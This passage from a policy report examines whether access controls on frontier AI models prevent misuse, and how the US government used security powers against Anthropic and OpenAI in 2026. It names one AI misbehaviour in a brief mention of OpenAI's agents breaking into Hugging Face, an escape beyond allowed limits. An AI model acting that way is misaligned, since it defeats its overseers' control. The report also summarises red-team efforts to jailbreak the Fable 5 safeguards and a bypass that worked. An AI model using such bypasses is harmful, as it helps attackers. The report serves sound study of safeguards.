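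The newspaper would probably rent the chips, so a cloud company, rather than an AI developer, could cut it off. It would still be safer than before, because it could move the same weights to a cloud company in another country, and no single developer could stop it. But if governments put expiring licences in data-centre chips, changing cloud companies would help only if a different office licensed the new company's chips.

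## Do access controls prevent the misuse that justifies them?

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that the power to refuse users has drawbacks. Supporters of access controls think these are worth accepting to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile states. If the controls prevent very little harm, there is no good reason to give anyone that power, however fairly they might use it. A reasonable person might tolerate some unfairness if the controls prevent a great deal of harm, and the question is then who should run them.

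An access control that can be bypassed can lose most of its effect on attackers and keep nearly all of its power over people who obey it, because attackers are more likely to keep trying. A ransomware gang may spend a week trying to get past a provider's refusal, while a journalist who is refused will probably give up.

### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that a detector monitors Fable 5's internal activity in every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. A blocked request usually goes to the older Opus 4.8. Before the June launch, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards, mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most hacking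 tasks.

Most of the testers worked from a set of tasks such as creating ransomware or exploiting a flaw. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that if a model failed, the likely reason would be the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
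| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The same kind of safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
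| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, later some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |

AISI, a government body that tests models, made the fastest progress and was still working on its attack when Fable 5 launched. It cautioned against using the time it needed to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic expected its classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it wrote in its June statement that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. At launch, Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

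The bug-bounty numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't go back a step after being blocked. But a real attacker would have to worry about losing their account.

The automated attacker's results are the best evidence of how much harm the safeguards prevent. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, so Fable 5's safeguards are much better. But older models could also do these tasks, so a criminal who wanted one done would attack Opus 4.8 instead. Safeguards on the strongest model prevent harm only on tasks where weaker models would fail. Writing a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine is one such task. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. At launch, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak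 of its live system on complex, realistic tasks.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers found another bypass, which prompted the government's suspension order. It got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass was real but gave attackers almost nothing they could not get from other models.

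Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks more requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) looked beyond hacking and tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The models resisted most of the attacks, but not all.

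### Later tests, and other companies' models

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worse in tests by the same British institute, AISI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

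Safeguards seem to be getting harder to break. In late 2025 the UK government reported that AISI had bypassed every system it had tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Several hours is still not long for a criminal group that expects to make millions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a further round of testing. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 200 questions and obtained useful information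 on two, both dual-use.

The four sessions matter more than their number suggests, because a real attacker can also use several models, while a provider can only test and control its own. Anthropic expects that the less capable models would have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, but outsiders cannot easily check this. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give AISI the less restricted version of the model before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. AISI, which had made the most progress against Fable 5 in June, therefore could not measure what the September safeguards were blocking.

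### How far behind the open models are

Even perfect access controls can't prevent misuse once attackers can download an equally capable model. AISI has published the most useful estimate of how long that takes for hacking. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and which was then the most capable open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on short, narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on simulated attacks with many steps, which puts it four to seven months behind those closed models. AISI's internal tests of earlier open models had found a gap of six to ten months.

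An older AISI report estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, based on outside data about AI capabilities in general. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An open model may answer a single security question nearly as well as a closed one but fail during a long attack, where one mistake can ruin every later step. The choice of closed model also matters, because a comparison with the best publicly available model leaves out a stronger one that only selected partners can use.

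The same problem affects comparisons between closed models. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By mid-May, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cited an AISI evaluation that found the generally available GPT-5.5 comparable, and added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good if the user gave it more help. Anthropic's lead in finding flaws therefore seems to have lasted only a few weeks. Its lead in exploiting them was longer. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview captured 69% of the available goals and GPT-5.5 captured 34%.

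Later models show the same pattern. With safeguards off, Opus 5 crashed 79.4% of the open-source targets in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 wrote a working Firefox exploit in only 52.4% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

AISI's figure of four to seven months describes the middle of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed GLM-5.2 in July, and other developers have released open models since. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model in December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A newer Kimi, K3.1 Pro, outscored Ergo on two coding tests. These scores show that a gap remains, but it can't be converted into months without knowing when a closed model first scored 65%. Coding skill is also only a rough guide to hacking skill.

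### What a few months are worth

A lead helps only if defenders use it. Suppose that a gated model lets them fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. The share still open after m months is:

0.85ᵐ

If defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, a three-month lead leaves about 61% (0.85³) of the flaws open when attackers get an equally good model, and a six-month lead leaves about 38% (0.85⁶). With AISI's range of four to seven months, about 52% to 32% remain open. Without access controls, attackers would have had the model on the first day, when every flaw was open.

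The 15% monthly repair rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If access controls exclude so many defenders that those with access fix only 5% of the remaining flaws each month, 74% of the flaws are still open after a six-month lead. A provider that vets applicants slowly can waste much of the lead that vetting gives defenders.

The model also leaves out new flaws. If new software adds flaws each month equal to 5% of the original number, the share open is 74% after three months instead of 61%, and 58% after six months instead of 38%. The share would never fall below a third, however long the lead lasted. The model also doesn't distinguish between writing a fix and installing it. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on systems that haven't installed the patch.

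The most serious omission is that an attacker needs only one way in. If a company's systems contain ten of these flaws, and each independently has a 38% chance of still being open after six months, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.62¹⁰, or about 99%. Fixing most flaws makes attacks harder and protects organisations with few weaknesses, but it does much less for a badly run network. AISI judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once inside, and those are probably the networks whose owners install patches last.

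This reasoning doesn't apply well to biology. Nobody can immunize a population against an unknown pathogen in six months, so a lead helps mainly because fewer people have the ability to cause harm while it lasts. Governments could use the time to stockpile protective equipment or screen orders for synthetic DNA, but access controls don't make them do so.

### Leaks through answers and through ports

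Distillation, training one model on another's answers, could shorten the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could also reach, so a per-account limit would not have stopped them. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8.

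On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

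The accounts and exchanges are good evidence that companies tried to copy Claude, but they don't show how much the copying helped. The narrowing gap that AISI measured fits either explanation. Checking whether the gap widens now that providers filter for distillation would be a better test, but nobody has published one. Gates on particular subjects probably help limit copying. If the public version of a model won't write exploits, a rival can't collect many from it. But the rival can still copy general programming skill, which is most of what a hacking model needs.

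Smuggling weakens controls on the chips that AI models run on. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The wide range shows how uncertain the scale of smuggling is. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving exports or attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

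The export controls still have some effect. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive in smaller lots and come without the manufacturer's support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This is fairly strong evidence, because he had no reason to make American policy look effective. The controls slow developers who need thousands of chips, but a criminal who wants to run a finished open model needs only a few and can rent them.

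### No measured effect on real attacks

There is no published evidence that access controls on a frontier model have reduced the number of real attacks or the damage they do. The tests above measure how hard it is to make a model help with an attack, but an attacker who fails with Fable 5 may succeed with another model or without AI.

Even a large effect would be hard to detect, because attacks rise and fall for many reasons, victims often don't report them, and nobody can count the attacks that a refusal prevented. The general release of GPT-5.5 weeks after Mythos Preview was not a clean natural experiment, since the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards too. Providers could publish much better evidence than they do by reporting how many people they caught seeking help with an attack, and how often investigators later linked those people to an attack carried out by other means. If most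 of them went on to attack anyway, the controls would have achieved little.

Until then, the case for gating rests on inference. That inference is reasonable when a model has a large lead in a skill that attackers want, as Mythos 5 does in writing exploits, but weak when several other models already have the skill.

### Who is delayed, and until when

Safeguards on a hosted model work best against people with little skill or patience. A lone amateur who needs help with every step of an attack will meet many refusals and may not know how to get past any of them. Organised criminals have the resources to look for a jailbreak, but they risk detection each time they use it, which should limit how many victims they reach. The safeguards are least effective against a capable state, which can employ people as skilled as AISI's testers, steal a model's weights or develop its own model. Chip controls,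 by contrast, can slow a state's developers by months or perhaps years but hardly affect an amateur.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that makes the time limit explicit. It measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, and if it adds nothing, the score is zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

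The same standard should apply to access controls. If a jailbreak that unlocks an ability no longer matters, neither does blocking that ability. Anthropic has partly acted on this. In June, Fable 5 blocked much of the work of finding software flaws. In September, Fable 5.1 let anyone look for them in source code, but it still blocked searches of compiled programs, whose source the user can't read, because attackers do that more often than defenders do.

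For the abilities that Anthropic first restricted in April, AISI's gap of four to seven months would put the end of the lead between August and November 2026. The lead may have lasted longer, since AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called that model a step up from earlier ones, and a larger jump takes longer to match. Finding out would require running the April tests on the newest open models. If one of them now writes Firefox exploits as well as Mythos Preview did, refusing a small security firm the same help does not protect anyone from criminals who have downloaded the open model.

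## Have safety controls been used for other ends? The United States in 2026

In February 2026 the US government barred its agencies from using Anthropic's models. In June it barred foreigners from using two of them, and then had OpenAI limit a new model to customers officials had approved. The government cited national security each time. Outsiders can test that explanation fairly well for the February ban, because Anthropic sued and the government had to give a judge its files. For the two later restrictions, they have company statements, a few unnamed sources and the claims in a lawsuit over the government's unpublished rules.

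### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The first dispute began with limits that Anthropic had placed on the government's use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. By January 2026 the military's terms allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

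In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The department did not want a vendor to be able to veto lawful military operations. Both positions were reasonable, and the military could have ended the dispute by buying from another company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help it switch.

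On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

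The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the reasons for the label in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

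Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which the press identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the department, before it acted, that the company had no objection to that use.

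### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, an older one on military procurement and a 2018 one on supply chain security. Only a federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and misapplied the procurement law. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. It also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the files showed which alternatives the department had considered.

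By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin compared this with what officials had done. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security. Michael had written in an email that a deal was close, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said that the NSA had begun using it. A supporter of the government could answer that armies sometimes need suppliers they don't trust, which would explain Hegseth's Defense Production Act threat. It explains Michael's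 email poorly, because he had written the risk memo himself.

The Washington court disagreed and on 25 September upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department can't keep using an old version for ever. On less intrusive measures, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

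Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the law targets deception and subversion, and a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract is doing neither. Under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand as law, since the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower procurement law. They disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive. The Washington majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that the company's advocacy on AI safety had not caused the exclusion. Lin also had to account for more government actions, because her case included the order to contractors and the ban covering all federal agencies, even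 a civilian agency that used Claude to summarise documents and had no stake in the rules for autonomous weapons.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with the company (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the appeals ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because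 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

A government victory on appeal would settle what the law allows but would not show that Anthropic was unusually dangerous. Every developer shapes its next model through training, so the majority's definition of manipulation could cover all of them. Anthropic differed by openly refusing two uses. That is relevant to the risk because a company that objects to a task is more likely to train its model to refuse it.

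But Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. Government lawyers later told Lin that the department feared secret changes to the model "regardless of" its contractual rights. If a signature would not have removed the danger, the department had no safety reason to withhold the label in exchange for one. The ultimatum used a security designation as a bargaining tool, whether or not the courts finally find it legal.

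The best defence of the department is that the military faces uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, that Lin gave this too little weight. The uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department could do, but it doesn't justify forbidding a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its own accounts office. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

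### The order of 12 June

While the lawsuits were under way, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. The *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply.

The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic believed the cause was a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, which officials had described to it only verbally. The company said the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. It considered the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research behind the order,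 also rejected the government's case. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for it.

The directive restricted foreigners' access but, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, did not require a general shutdown. Fable 5 had gone out to hundreds of millions of people, however, and email addresses, payment cards and most American driving licences don't show citizenship. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may never learn who they are. Anthropic had little time to comply, and any foreigner it missed could have put it in breach of export law, so it disabled both models for everyone.

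On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5 stayed offline despite its stronger safeguards, which critics thought was backwards. A sensible explanation is that officials could approve each organisation that received Mythos 5, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks the Amazon technique, and government testers had examined it, so the reversal has a plausible technical explanation. The original order is harder to explain on technical grounds if, as Anthropic says, other companies' models could already do the same work. No similar letter to OpenAI about GPT-5.5 is publicly known.

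### About twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its own restriction on the day Mythos 5 returned. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name them. It said that it was acting at the administration's request, that it expected wider release within weeks, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

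This claim comes from the company concerned, unlike many later claims about government approval. OpenAI also had some safety reasons for a gradual release. It judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and that the model did not cross its risk threshold. But it acknowledged there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined Sol with other tools. That possibility supports starting with a small group, but doesn't explain why officials should choose its members.

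The officials had not finished writing the rules either. They were 24 days into the 60 that Trump's order allowed for the framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

OpenAI could in principle have refused, but its main rival had just lost two models within hours of receiving a letter, and OpenAI could not know whether refusing would bring it a similar letter. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit distribution. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

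Sol later became OpenAI's general model, so the restriction was temporary. It still gave about 20 organisations a head start over their competitors, who couldn't find out which organisations had early access.

### GOLD EAGLE and the partner lists

On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws required by the June order. Companies report flaws, and officials decide which are most urgent and coordinate the repairs. The White House said the programme had already begun work, but did not name any participating company or state any terms or legal basis.

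GOLD EAGLE does not obviously restrict anyone's use of a model. But members may hear about flaws before others do, which is valuable for the same reason as early access to a model that finds them. A bank that learns of a flaw in its software on Monday can fix it before a rival hears of it on Friday. If officials let only friendly companies join, the others would be easier to attack.

The programme also depends on Congress. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. When GOLD EAGLE began, that protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Protect Democracy objected that legislators would have to vote on renewal without seeing the programme's terms.

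Three days after the announcement, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the companies needed government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, which the companies had previously drawn up themselves. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

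The reply contradicts the report less than it seems to, because a company can volunteer for a scheme and then find that officials choose its customers. OpenAI had described roughly this in June. Anthropic's joint review of applicants for its top cyber tier confirms that officials have a say over one group of users, but not that they can overrule the company, which the word "approval" would imply.

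By mid-July, a company that wanted to become a trusted partner would have had trouble finding out whom to ask. Under the June order, developers and the government would choose partners together, but government agencies had designated the partners for Mythos 5, and the administration had approved OpenAI's customers for Sol. Constantin describes GOLD EAGLE as the way officials controlled access, while the White House had presented it as a way to coordinate repairs. When Protect Democracy sued in September, the government still had not published the names of the Mythos 5 partners or the criteria for choosing them.

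### An unclassified framework that stayed secret

The framework was finished by its August deadline. An unnamed White House official acknowledged to reporters that it was not classified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Protect Democracy, the framework had been seen by some AI companies, the businesses it would affect most. Their smaller competitors and their customers did not know what it contained.

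On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It did not ask for the classified tests or the scores that trigger a review. One agency replied that it would need more than 20 days, and two others missed the deadline for answering its request for faster handling.

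No agency had produced any records by 1 September, when the group sued and asked the court to order their release by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has not earned blind trust because it has already retaliated against an AI company for its red lines. This is a plaintiff's argument, but Lin had made a similar finding five days earlier.

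The lawsuit could be useful even if the agencies refuse to release any records, because Protect Democracy has asked for a list of every record they withhold, with the legal reason for each. Such a list can show that selection criteria exist, or that officials have been choosing partners without any, but not whether officials followed the criteria.

Secrecy also harms safety. Within about six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had published a 37-page report on the failure, and two independent research groups had published an analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy argues that researchers trying to prevent another such escape cannot tell whether the government's review checks for it. If it doesn't, an outsider who had read the framework might have pointed out the omission.

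In November the Associated Press reported that government evaluators of AI models answer to the White House. If so, an evaluator who found that a restricted model was harmless would be reporting this to the people who might have wanted the restriction. That would make the evaluations weaker evidence that a decision was made for technical reasons, even if their findings were correct.

### The five questions

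The table puts the five questions from the start of the report to each step.

| Step | Risk named | Does the criterion fit the risk? | Who decided | Can outsiders check? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and supply chain label, February–March | Anthropic might alter or disable Claude | Partly for military systems, badly for everyone else | Trump and Hegseth | Yes, through the lawsuits | In court, afterwards |
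| Order of 12 June | National security; a jailbreak, by Anthropic's account | Badly | Commerce Department | Hardly; the letter gave no details | Anthropic could seek a licence; its users had no route |
| Return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Hacking | Plausibly | Government agencies | No | None made public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | Hacking | Unknown | The administration, with OpenAI's consent | No | None made public |
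| GOLD EAGLE, July | Unrepaired software flaws | Unknown | Four agencies | No | None made public |
| Partner approval and framework, July–August | Hacking | Unknown | Disputed | Only companies that have seen the text | None made public |

The June order does badly on the second question because a jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality. Nationality would be a better criterion if the fear was use of the model by foreign intelligence services, and one of the legal grounds in the letter did concern them. But that fear would not explain barring Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company could identify and supervise.

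Several other entries in that column are "unknown", which matters because the working definition of a political control includes decisions whose reasons no outsider can check. Protect Democracy says that neither the public nor Congress has seen the rules. If that is right, and no cleared inspector has seen the reasons either, the choice of partners counts as political under that definition, even if officials made every decision honestly.

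Of these cases, the Pentagon dispute has the worst evidence of motive, but it was also the best checked by outsiders. Anthropic could read the government's reasons and get part of the decision reversed. That took more than five months and cost a great deal in legal fees, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford. None of the customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June was in the same position.

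### Improvised policy or leverage

One reading of the record is that officials were sincerely worried and improvised their policy. Anthropic's April warning about Mythos had given them reason to worry. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that the warning had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington and that there was "some truth to it". Officials then heard of a bypass in a model with hundreds of millions of users, and used the only tool that could take effect the same day. The order applied by nationality because export law does.

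This reading explains much of what followed. The government restored defenders' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks and removed the remaining controls soon after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. It also restricted OpenAI, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. The public record contains no demand that Anthropic change its politics, drop its lawsuits or accept the Pentagon's terms in return for Fable 5. Muddle also explains the partner lists well, since a government that planned to use them as rewards would probably have agreed on who ran them.

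The other reading is that officials used security powers to gain leverage over the companies. In February they did so openly, by telling Anthropic to sign or take the label. When it refused, Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" unless it helped with the changeover. Less than four months later, another department took Anthropic's best models offline with a letter that gave no details. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so an unpredictable order would be especially costly, and they might agree to a great deal in private to avoid one.

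Even if the June letter was an honest mistake, it gave the government leverage over other developers. They learned that the government could withdraw a model within hours, and OpenAI accepted a customer list two weeks later. The next official who wants a favour from a developer will have that leverage without having to mention the letter.

The ultimatum, the public insults and Michael's email make leverage the better explanation for February and March, at least for the measures that went beyond the Pentagon's own systems. Improvisation seems more likely for June, mainly because officials restricted both companies and lifted the order after a technical fix. That judgement is tentative because private conversations would not appear in the public record, and Hegseth's threat became public only because Anthropic chose to fight.

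Commerce's files from before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June could change this conclusion. If they contain a technical assessment that found Fable 5 unusually dangerous, even a mistaken one, it becomes much more likely that the order was a sincere security measure. It becomes less likely if officials had already heard that GPT-5.5 could do the same and restricted only Anthropic. The messages about lifting the order matter as much. A condition about classifiers would suggest a security policy, while one about the lawsuits or the military contract would be close to proof that officials used the order as leverage.

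For the partner lists, the names of the successful applicants would not be enough. Suppose that 60 equally qualified companies applied for 20 places, and that 10 of the 60 had criticised the administration. If officials ignored the criticism, the chance that all 10 critics would be refused is:

(40/60) × (39/59) × … × (31/51) ≈ 1.1%

Such an unlikely result would need an explanation, though the critics might have had weaker applications. But someone who saw only the 20 winners would not know whether 10 critics had applied or none. To tell favouritism from chance, an investigator would need to know which companies were refused and what reasons officials gave, and then compare those companies with similar ones that got in.

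## Can those who control access be held to account?

A control on access to an AI model is accountable when its operator must give reasons for a decision to someone who can check and correct it, and contestable when the people affected can challenge the decision and get it reversed. Few of the controls in use in 2026 are accountable or contestable. Rules can require that records of applications be kept and handed over to investigators, who cannot compare refused applicants with successful ones without them.

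Some lawyers and researchers think that laws and the design of an access control can constrain whoever runs it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a defined process for restricting frontier models. In his June essay, Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous releases and for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Sceptics answer that any such control ends up serving whoever captures it. A president can dismiss the officials who run it, appoint a friendly reviewer or declare an emergency, while leaving the safeguards in place on paper. Convinced sceptics therefore think the only safe option is not to build one.

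The advice not to build off switches comes too late for hosted models, because a provider can always stop serving them. Nobody had built a nationality switch into Fable 5, but a letter was still enough to take it offline. The advice is more useful for chips, since most of the off switches proposed for them don't exist yet. For hosted models, safeguards can increase the number of people an official must persuade or remove before misusing the power, and the amount of evidence this leaves.

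### What a law could require

A law can limit officials by naming the risk that justifies a restriction, because a judge can then check the order against that risk. The wording has to be narrow, as the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) illustrates. The Commerce Department had put the operator of a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its Entity List, which generally bars foreign parties from receiving American exports, because it concluded that the company used forced labour. The company argued that the section creating the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not to human rights. The judges thought this argument unlikely to succeed, because another clause lets the department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, and the act's aims include American foreign policy in general. Officials could use a clause that broad for bad aims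 as well as for good ones such as stopping forced labour.

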